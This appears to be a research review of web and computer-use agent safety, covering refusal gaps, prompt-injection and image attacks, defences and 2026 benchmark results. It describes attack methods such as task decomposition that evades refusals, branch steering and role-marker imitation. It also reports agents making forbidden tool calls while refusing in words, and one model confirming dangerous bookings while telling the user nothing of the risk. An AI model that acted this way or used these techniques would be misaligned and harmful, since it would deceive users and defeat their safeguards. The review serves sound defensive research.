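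In the agent format, Llama's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. The separation was 0.834 along a refusal direction calculated from agent inputs, yet the model refused only 3% of the time. So most of the distinction remained but no longer led to a refusal.

This explanation fits the larger models of 2024 less well. Kumar and colleagues found that imitation tools alone made little difference to these models, and Chiang and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o when they added only a list of possible actions. Developers may already have trained the larger models to refuse when tools are present, which would leave long histories and step-by-step work as the weak points.

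### Refusing in words while acting

Even a model that refuses in words may take the harmful action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tools for tasks such as looking up patient records. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call while refusing in their written answer. This still happened 219 times in about 4,500 jailbreak runs where the system prompt told the model to check whether an action was authorised.

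Many of these contradictions may be less strange than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written answer that came after the last tool call. A model could have opened the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. That would be reasonable caution in a chat, where only the answer matters, but it comes too late for an agent if the forbidden call has already sent a file.

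How often the models avoided forbidden calls also depended heavily on the system prompt. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied across prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected. Software that blocked forbidden calls prevented leaks, but the models didn't attempt fewer of these calls.

In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two small open models and found that a defence could make the final answer safe while the agent's plan, memory or tool use remained unsafe. Tests designed for chatbots check only the final answer, so they would pass such an agent.

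### Small steps hide the purpose

An agent that works on one small step at a time may not notice the steps' combined effect. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, using agents that read screenshots. In these tests, the user makes an innocent request, and the danger comes from what the agent finds or does, such as opening an email with a malicious program attached.

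The researchers chose 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but had never refused inside CoAct-1, a system in which GPT-5 divides the task into parts and another model carries them out. Claude did something harmful in 27.9% of the tasks when given the original requests again, and in 79.1% when given GPT-5's list of parts instead. In one case, Claude recognised a phishing email when given the user's request, but downloaded and ran the attached program when given the list of parts.

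The researchers then asked Claude to work out the user's goal from the list and used its answer as the request. The rate was 86.1%, so the list had lost information that Claude couldn't recover. Ding and colleagues picked tasks on which the two set-ups had already behaved differently, so the effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

The planning model also refused less often when it handed over work in smaller parts. Of 80 tasks, GPT-5 refused five when it had to hand over at most two steps at a time, and 15 when it could hand over the whole task at once. Writing one complete instruction forced it to spell out the harmful sequence.

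When the two Claude models worked alone and refused a task, they almost always refused at the first step. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models check for danger at the start and rarely check again. Other agents do stop later. In a different set of tasks, where the danger became clear only partway through, about half of the DeepSeek runs that stopped did so at a booking form.

### Answering a question and doing a task

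Those bookings come from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which compares how the same models judge a set of pages and how they act on them. Nobody attacks the agent in these tests. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the hot tub at 40 °C. The agent should stop, ask, or book something safer. There are 600 such tasks, each with a harmless version (here, a tub at 32 °C), and the booking site's own records show what the agent did. Most of the agents see emails and booking details only in screenshots.

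The researchers also showed several models all the pages of a task at once and asked them whether to proceed. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the dangerous bookings and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. As agents, they made 18% to 51% of the dangerous bookings, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked about the same pages.

The scaffold may account for part of this gap. It gave the agent only the three most recent screenshots and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so a health note from an email could be gone by the time the agent confirmed the booking. To examine this, Zhou and colleagues paused one DeepSeek model on the confirmation page and asked it whether to continue. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of dangerous cases when the health note was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2% to 14% when the note was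 in the email.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A later version of DeepSeek described the conflict in its written reasoning before confirming more than 80% of its dangerous bookings. It then usually told the user the booking was done and didn't mention the risk. The 80% figure relies on two other language models to classify the reasoning, and written reasoning may not reflect what drives a decision. Still, the pattern resembles the apologies followed by actions that Kumar and colleagues saw.

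The location of a warning also mattered, more than who wrote it. The researchers added one sentence stating the danger, either to the user's instruction or to the colleague's email. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 7.6% of the dangerous bookings when the sentence was in the instruction and 58.3% when it was in the email. With reasoning, the figures were 2.2% and 16.4%. When the user's instruction quoted the colleague's sentence word for word, the model made almost as few dangerous bookings as when the user gave the warning directly.

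An agent that gives less weight to text on the screen should be harder to hijack with an injected instruction, but it is also more likely to overlook a real warning. Training a model to distrust web pages could make it miss more of these warnings.

### When the attacker is not the user

Most of the evidence so far concerns harmful requests or hazards that nobody planted. Third-party attacks often aim at ordinary actions that a model has no reason to refuse, so better refusal training wouldn't necessarily help. Pan and colleagues offer some evidence that the two problems overlap. Before acting, their models judged each request with the tools described in plain text. This lowered the average success rate of prompt injections across four models from 25.6% to 2.5%, but these agents used tools without seeing a screen.

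*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong framework for agents. A recipe for a poison is harmful whoever reads it, so a model can learn to recognise such content. But whether a purchase is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the paper argues that this information is missing from the text the model sees. That claim is too strong for simple cases, because a request to compare prices plainly doesn't authorise a purchase. The argument is stronger when the user leaves something unspecified, such as how much the agent may spend.

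An agent also has to follow some of a web page's directions, such as a message that a date is missing or a button that leads to the next form, while a chatbot summarising the page does not. In email tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more likely to follow malicious instructions when its task was to reply than when it was to summarise. This is close to a comparison between an agent and a chatbot, since summarising requires no action.

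An agent's mistakes do more harm than a chat model's, because an agent may complete a bad purchase before the user notices the price. An agent also encounters new content at every step, which gives an attacker more than one chance.

Other features of an agent make attacks harder. A user who tries to jailbreak a chatbot sees each answer and can try again, while a seller attacking a shopping agent controls one listing and usually doesn't know what the shopper has asked for. An altered photograph also has less effect within a full screenshot than on its own. Even if it misleads the model, the attack succeeds only if the scaffold turns the model's reply into the click the attacker wants.

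Suppose an altered photograph misleads a model in 40% of chats about it. An agent might open the seller's page in half of its runs, misread the photograph in 20% of those, and make the purchase the seller wants after 80% of the misreadings. The attack would then succeed in 8% of runs. A harmful request from the user avoids most of these obstacles because it is in the model's input from the start. The jump from 12% to 74% therefore can't be used to estimate how much more vulnerable agents are to sellers and advertisers.

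### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap has narrowed for some leading commercial models, though recent tests don't match chat and agent requests as closely as BrowserART did. In chats, these models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a refusal rate of 99.78% on single requests. As a computer-use agent, the model acted harmfully in 9.3% of tasks when Ding and colleagues ran OS-Harm, a benchmark that mixes malicious requests, injections and the agent's own mistakes. On their own benchmark of innocent requests with hidden dangers, it acted harmfully in at least one of three runs on 48% of tasks. Those requests contain nothing to refuse, so the 48% measures whether the agent notices danger during the task. The rate fell substantially when they reworded the requests to be openly malicious.

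The newest models in the tests by Zhou and colleagues performed much better, partly because they did less. The table leaves out the models that specialise in operating screens.

| Model and reasoning setting | Dangerous bookings made | Harmless bookings completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, off | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% |
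| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Open models and other models available online | 17.5–91.6% | 91.8–99.6% |

At the high setting, GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of steps in 93% of the dangerous tasks, so its 0.2% isn't a sign of caution. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the low setting are better evidence of progress, since they completed about four fifths of the harmless bookings and made few or none of the dangerous ones.

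Anthropic now tests malicious requests to computer-use agents separately from harmful requests in chats. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models do. In coding, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

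## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences limit what an agent can do, so they still hold when an attacker fools the model. They also greatly reduce performance, and the strictest design tested on desktop agents kept at most 57% of normal performance. Warnings in the prompt and programs that detect injected text reduce performance less, but they miss many attacks, and attackers who know about them can often get around them. When Han and colleagues tested defences against WebMirage's altered photographs, the only one that nearly stopped the attack also made the agent nearly useless.

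### Warnings in the prompt

Adding a warning to an agent's prompt takes almost no effort, but neither of the two warnings Wu and colleagues tested made the agent more robust. They used the GPT-4o agent with an open captioner, where the captioner attack had succeeded in 31% of runs. In one prompt, they told the model to trust the screenshot over the text if the two disagreed, and to ignore adversarial instructions. In a stricter prompt, they told it to stop the task as soon as it noticed a disagreement or an adversarial instruction. Both prompts rely on the model noticing that one caption among many doesn't match a small picture.

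The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase the page's text before the policy model read it, hoping to weaken the attacker's wording. This lowered the attack's success rate to 27.5%, a difference of about seven runs out of 200, which could be due to chance. A faithful paraphrase keeps the attacker's false claims, and each one requires another call to GPT-4o.

These tests used attacks prepared without the defence in mind. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt defences on the tool-using agents of AgentDojo. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wordings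 succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

### Altering or rechecking the images

An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so a shop or an agent could try to disrupt it by processing every image. Han and colleagues did this to all the product pictures on a page, including the attacker's, and also tried giving page elements random labels. Clean accuracy in the table is the share of tasks the agent still gets right when there is no attack. It starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks the agent had completed.

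| Defence | Clean accuracy | WebMirage's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Random element labels (SeeAct, retail tasks) | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The defences in the last two rows protect less than they appear to, because much of the drop in attack success comes from damage to the agent. Dividing attack success by clean accuracy gives 0.78 for the strong noise and 0.74 for the random labels, compared with 0.92 for no defence. This crude measure suggests that the attack still works on most of the tasks the agent can do.

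Random labels make it harder for WebMirage's image to make the model reply with the label the attacker wants. At every step, the defence replaces each label, normally one or two letters in SeeAct, with a new six-character code such as D7F3C9, one of nearly 17 million possibilities. Even without an attack, the small models in this test usually failed to choose the right item by its code. Han and colleagues suggest that training could restore the lost accuracy, but they don't know whether the defence would still protect the model.

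The researchers tested the random labels only against images they had optimised for ordinary labels. An attacker who expected random labels could optimise images for them, and one who knew that a shop compresses its images could optimise for compression too.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They asked GPT-4o to caption each picture on the page separately, and replaced the page's caption if the two disagreed. This cut the captioner attack's success to almost zero. The check requires an extra model call for every picture on the page.

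The check can also fail if an attacker targets GPT-4o's own captions. Wu and colleagues used the CLIP attack's results on those captions to calculate that such an attacker could succeed in at most 38% of runs, but they didn't run the attack against the check.

A consistency check barely helped against WebMirage. The attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. The check tests whether the agent has misdescribed a picture, but WebMirage can succeed even when the description is correct. For example, the agent can correctly describe a grey blanket and still choose it over better ones.

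### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" builds a defence into the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message first, the user's message second, and text from tools, including web pages, last. This defence may explain why GPT-4o resisted injected orders better than GPT-4V.

For training examples in which the instructions agree, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. When instructions conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To make examples for web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections into search results and rewarded it when the injections confused the first model.

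Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same training without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of training, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. General ability stayed about the same. The main drawback was that the model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

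The method fits web agents imperfectly because Wallace and colleagues trained the model to ignore every instruction on a website, and a web agent has to follow some of them. They accept, for example, that a model should follow a link saying "click here" if the link leads to what the user wants.

The training also covered only text, while many web agents read pages as screenshots. Wallace and colleagues compared the training with a prompt that spelled out the hierarchy and ranked instructions in images above text from tools. In a web agent, that ranking would give an injected sentence more authority in the screenshot than in the accessibility tree, although both come from the same page.

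The hierarchy also depends on the scaffold giving each piece of text the right label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything with a privileged label, including an attacker's text that the scaffold has mislabelled. The ChatInject attack imitates the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, so that text from a tool appears to have a higher rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, but adding ranks doesn't remove the dependence on correct labels.

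Wallace and colleagues tested their model on attacks it hadn't seen, but not on attacks optimised against the finished model. They expected powerful attacks of this kind to succeed, and later results on related methods support that expectation. According to *AdvSim2Real* (2026), attacks optimised against the trained model get past both StruQ, which trains models to treat outside text as data, and Meta SecAlign, another training-based defence.

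### Training an agent against an attacker

A developer can also train an agent on pages that an attacker keeps changing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST) for agents that read both the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

The researchers first measured whether the screenshot or the tree matters more to an attacker. The agent worked on MiniWob++, a collection of small web exercises such as picking a date, and had made-up private data such as a password. The attacker, the same Gemma 3 27B model with a different prompt, added fake forms and messages to the page's code. Normally this changes both inputs, but the researchers could show the agent a clean version of either one. An attack succeeded if the private data appeared in one of the agent's actions.

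| Input the attack altered | Private data leaked | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 36.9% |
| Accessibility tree only | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| Screenshot only | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Both | 35.7% | 15.8% |

With 1,000 runs per row, the ten-point gap between altering the tree and altering the screenshot is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small further increase from altering both could be. Liu and colleagues think visual attacks work better because developers do most safety training on text. A fake dialogue box may also be more convincing as a picture than as a few lines in a list.

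The training then has three stages. In the first, a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, learns by imitating successful runs by the 27B model. It learns both to complete tasks and to write attacks, with a different prompt for each role. Some of the runs contain no attack, so that the model doesn't mistake ordinary pages for attacks too often.

The second stage teaches the model to continue its task on an attacked page. The researchers take a successful run on clean pages and have the 27B model add an attack to each page. Another model, which is given both versions of the page, writes reasoning that leads to the original correct action and never mentions the attack. The 12B model trains on the attacked page, this reasoning and the correct action.

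In the third stage, the model plays both the agent and the attacker. The agent scores +1 if it finishes the task without leaking the data, the attacker scores +1 if the data leaks, and each scores −1 otherwise. An agent that refuses to do anything therefore scores −1, the same as one that leaks the data.

The model plays each task 16 times, and training compares each run with the others:

$$\hat{A}_n = \frac{r_n - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

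Here $r_n$ is the score in run $n$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the agent succeeds in 4 of the 16 runs, those runs get a value of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes actions from runs with positive values more likely and actions from runs with negative values less likely.

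Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 28 MiniWob++ tasks held out from training and on about 100 VisualWebArena tasks, a type it had never trained on.

| Agent | MiniWob++, data leaked | MiniWob++, task completed | VisualWebArena, data leaked | VisualWebArena, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
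| After training on attacked pages | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After playing against itself | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Original model with a security prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Fully trained model with the prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The full training halved leaks on VisualWebArena, and most of the reduction came from the last stage. The share of tasks completed there rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, but this is a difference of about four tasks and is weak evidence of an improvement. The gain on MiniWob++ is much clearer.

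A security prompt alone prevented more leaks than the training did. Liu and colleagues argue that it did so by making the agent avoid acting at all, which they call "refusal collapse". But the drop in task completion on VisualWebArena, from 6.2% to 3.1%, is only about three tasks, and on MiniWob++ the agent with the prompt completed slightly more tasks than the original agent. The prompt also worked far better than the warnings Wu and colleagues tried, perhaps because keeping a password private is easier for a model than noticing a false caption.

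The attacker in this table was a fixed model that hadn't trained against the finished agent. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues paired agents and attackers from different points in the training. Training the agent for ten rounds lowered the original attacker's success rate from 7.1% to 4.9%, but an attacker trained for five rounds succeeded about three times as often as the original. The rates in the table would probably be higher against an attacker that kept adapting. The study also covers only leaked data, not purchases or other unwanted actions.

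*AdvSim2Real* extends the idea by using one model to generate new tasks, another to write the injections and a third to simulate the web pages. Training can therefore continue after the agent has mastered its first tasks. When the attacker was Kimi-K3, a leading model that took no part in the training, the agent's task completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, but it still failed more than two thirds of the tasks.

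### Detecting injections

A detector examines the page before the agent acts and stops the agent if it finds an attack. Developers can add one without retraining the agent's model. *WAInjectBench* tested 12 detectors on text and images from six published attacks. The best individual detectors for text and for images both used GPT-4o, prompted to classify the input as malicious or not. The table shows how often these two caught each attack.

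| Attack | GPT-4o reading the text | GPT-4o viewing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden form fields that contain instructions | 92% | 78% |
| Forum posts and code issues | 61% | 93% |
| Pop-ups that mention the user's task | 1% | 75% |
| Altered product photographs whose captions contain instructions | 40% | 3% |
| Altered product photographs whose captions are only false | 0% | 3% |
| Pixel changes across the whole page | – | 0% |

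The 3% in the image column is a single rate for all the altered product photographs.

The text detector looks for explicit instructions, so it misses captions that only misdescribe a product. It also misses almost all the pop-ups because their other text obscures the instruction. The image detector usually detects the pop-up itself. Neither detector catches many of the pixel attacks. Combining all the image detectors raises detection to 29% for altered photographs and 13% for whole-page changes, but the combination wrongly flags 17% of harmless screenshots.

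Small false-alarm rates add up because a page contains many pieces of text. The combined text detectors wrongly flag 2.48% of harmless comments. Pages in that part of the test had 6.7 comments on average, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on such a page is

$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.7} \approx 15.5\%$$

If every alarm stops the agent, it would abandon about one such page in six for no reason.

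Detectors also struggle with attacks that differ from those they trained on. One simple detector trained on malicious posts caught 90% of posts of that kind, but none of the other attacks. When the researchers rewrote the posts by hand to remove explicit instructions, the share caught by the GPT-4o text detector fell from 70% to 36%. The researchers did not optimise any attacks against the detectors, so a determined attacker could probably evade them more often.

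Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors work. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that *WAInjectBench* has no pairs of pages that differ only in the injection, so a detector might do well by recognising other differences between the malicious and harmless samples. *BrowseSafe++* includes such pairs and draws most of its injections from real use.

Han and colleagues tested WebSentinel, a detector for injected text, against WebMirage, and the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time. A seller who alters only a photograph leaves the listing's text unchanged, so there is no injected text for the detector to find.

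### Checking actions and asking the user

A guardrail can examine what the agent is about to do instead of looking for signs of an attack. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had people label 4,939 actions on 193 real websites by their likely consequences. Opening a page is "safe", adding an item to a basket is "low" risk because the user can easily undo it, and sending an email or deleting an account is "high" risk. When the risk of a proposed action exceeds a level the user has set, the agent pauses, and the user can approve, reject or change the action.

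The best existing model, GPT-4o, labelled only 57.5% of actions correctly on average. Training on the labelled actions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 37% to about 80%. The trained model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites in categories it was trained on, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, two categories missing from its training data. The high-risk actions it missed would go ahead without the user's approval.

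The guardrail also flags harmless actions. Zheng and colleagues found that models often flagged a "Checkout" button that only opens the next page, or an early step in a long form that has no effect until the user submits the form. Each false alarm interrupts the user, and people who see many may start approving requests without reading them.

The WebGuard guardrail did not lower the success rate of the WebMirage attack, which stayed at 91.9%. WebGuard rates actions by their consequences, and WebMirage changes only which product the agent acts on. Clicking the attacker's blanket, for example, carries the same risk as clicking any other blanket. A stricter setting would stop the agent before it adds the attacker's blanket to the basket, but it would do the same for every legitimate purchase.

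Asking the user to confirm a purchase could still prevent some of the harm, because the hijacked click comes before any payment. But the user would have to notice that the agent chose the wrong product. This is easy if they wanted a red blanket and the agent chose a grey one, but much harder if the blanket is red and they don't know that the shop also had a cheaper one.

Zheng and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so they didn't test an adaptive attacker either. Because the guardrail looks at the same page as the agent, an attacker might be able to mislead it too. The study measured how well models label actions, so it doesn't show how well users decide what to approve.

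### Limiting what a page can influence

Attackers can't persuade ordinary software to ignore a rule, as they can a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. These tests covered only leaked secrets, which are specific enough for software to check for. No comparable filter can recognise when an agent has chosen a bad product.

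A more general approach divides the agent's work between two models. One plans the task and never receives untrusted content, while the other reads that content but can't change the plan. CaMeL takes this approach for agents that use software tools. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it is much more secure than Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks.

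*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to computer-use agents. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before any model processes the screen. As the program runs, it queries a separate vision model about the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where the search box is, and uses the answers to choose among the steps already written. An injected instruction to email the user's files has no effect unless the program already contains a step that emails them.

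The planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of leading models' performance but improved some small open models by up to 19%.

An attacker can't break this protection against new instructions by improving their wording. But Foerster and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. In an attack they call "branch steering", this attacker misleads the vision model into choosing a harmful branch. For example, if the plan includes a step to close cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one. The vision model then gives the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

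The researchers tried two further checks, comparing the vision model's answer with the page's code and asking a second vision model to confirm it, and designed an attack on each. The fake cookie notice targets the first check by changing the page's code as well as its appearance. An altered banner image targets the second, as it can make the vision model give a plausible explanation for the wrong click.

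*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested branch steering on 101 tasks. The attack succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents that separate planning from reading, so separation alone gave little protection. The paper's defence, COBRA, restricts in advance what each branch may do, including which websites it may contact and what values it may send to a tool. For example, a branch meant to close a cookie notice would not be allowed to open an unknown site, even if the vision model clicked on the wrong thing.

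Limits like these can stop an agent from sending data to a stranger's website or, with a suitable rule, from spending more than the user allows. They are less useful against an attacker who sells on the site where the user wants to shop, because the agent would buy either the attacker's blanket or the right one in the same way. A rule could name the right product only if the user already knew which one it was, and then the agent wouldn't need to choose.

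## How robust are the agents in use in 2026?

The leading agents of 2026 resist nearly all injected instructions in their developers' tests, but security researchers have used such instructions to take over commercial AI browsers. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without added safeguards and in none with them. In June and August, two security firms showed AI browsers leaking credentials and sending messages on an attacker's behalf. These findings are compatible, partly because a low average success rate can include a few attacks that work very reliably.

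### What 3.7% and zero count

The 3.7% means that about 48 of 1,290 attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic built 129 test environments in which the agent was certain to meet an attack, either in a screenshot or in the page's text. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, and each environment allowed ten attempts. Software in each environment checked whether the injection had worked.

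| Model, reasoning on | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The 48 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from only 11 scenarios, so in those scenarios the attack worked in more than 40% of attempts. The 12 successes against Sonnet 5 were spread over nine scenarios. Sonnet 5 therefore looks four times as robust when measured by attempts, but only slightly more robust when measured by scenarios. An attacker who wants a page that works repeatedly would do better against Opus 5.

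Auto mode uses probes to look for injected instructions in what the agent reads and a classifier to block dangerous actions. It reduced Mythos 5's rate from 29.7% to zero, and only one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 with it on, so much of the credit for Opus 5's zero belongs to the safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the zero requires auto mode, but its headline gives the model too much credit.

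Safeguards have improved, as have models. In a different browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not rule out some risk. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about 5% of the time.

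The two set-ups also leave out users who leave auto mode off. Anthropic ran the test in its Claude Cowork product, which always uses the probes, so nobody runs Cowork without safeguards. Users with auto mode off have the probes but not the action classifier, and Anthropic's July and September results include no browser rate for that combination.

The probes alone may give less protection to agents that use a screen. When Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, targeted Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, the probes lowered the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use.

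### When an older model answers

A user who selects one model may get another. Anthropic's newest models have filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when a filter blocks a request, an older model answers it. In September, Anthropic included this switch in its prompt injection tests for the first time.

The September browser test had 110 scenarios, again with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times, a rate of 2.64%. But 20 of those were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in 11% of attempts, and one was against Opus 5. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts where Opus 4.8 took over and about 0.9% of those that Fable 5.1 handled throughout. The attempts that triggered a filter may have differed in other ways, so the models alone may not explain the whole gap. No attack succeeded with auto mode on.

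The switch also changed Opus 5's coding results. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September, with the same number of scenarios and attempts in both tests. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's cybersecurity filter blocked about 60% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that the filter blocks. With fewer blocked requests, attackers should have fewer chances to attack Opus 4.8, if the rest of the system is at least as robust as before.

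### Comparing developers

Anthropic's browser test covers only its own models, but Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparison of models from different companies. Gray Swan collects injections from public competitions, keeps those that work on many models, and runs them against new models. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers helped build the benchmark. The attacks are designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment.

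The version Anthropic used in July had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in coding, tool use and computer use, and the September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, and these results are in the September column of the table. Each figure is the probability that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

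| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

All three models with two results did worse on the newer version, and Opus 5's rate more than doubled within two months. The new attacks and scenarios are the more likely cause. The switch to older models, which applied to the Claude models only in September, could also be part of the reason, but Fable 5's attack rate was slightly lower when an older model answered (1.13%) than when it answered itself (1.43%). A model's rate can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

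The comparison probably understates Claude's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards, while OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

The overall rate also makes screen-based agents look safer than they are. Across fifteen attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% overall but 4.1% in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

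Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test, where it withstood 99.79% of injections placed in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models against an attacker of this kind, so they could be better at resisting its attacks than those of other attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

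GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary greatly between tests. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's injections succeeded against it. But when OpenAI gave it a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information, it followed them in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this scenario to provoke such behaviour. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the improper instructions.

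Google had not published its own injection results for its Gemini 3 models when VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026. The Gemini 3.7 Flash figure in the table comes from Gray Swan's tests. Google has since released Gemini 4, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, so most of these results are for models that already have successors.

### From one attempt to fifteen

In July's Gray Swan results, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the fifteen-attempt rate would be $1-(1-0.002)^{15}$, or 3.0%, rather than the published 2.0%.

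Rounding could explain some of the difference, but not all of it. A published 0.2% can stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives between 2.2% and 3.7% for fifteen independent attempts, still above 2.0%.

For Fable 5.1, the rate for fifteen attempts can be estimated from the rate for one. The published one-attempt rate of 0.1% implies 1.5% for fifteen, but the published figure is 1.0%. The gap comes from rounding. Anthropic's underlying counts add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which implies 1.05% for fifteen attempts, close to the published 1.0%.

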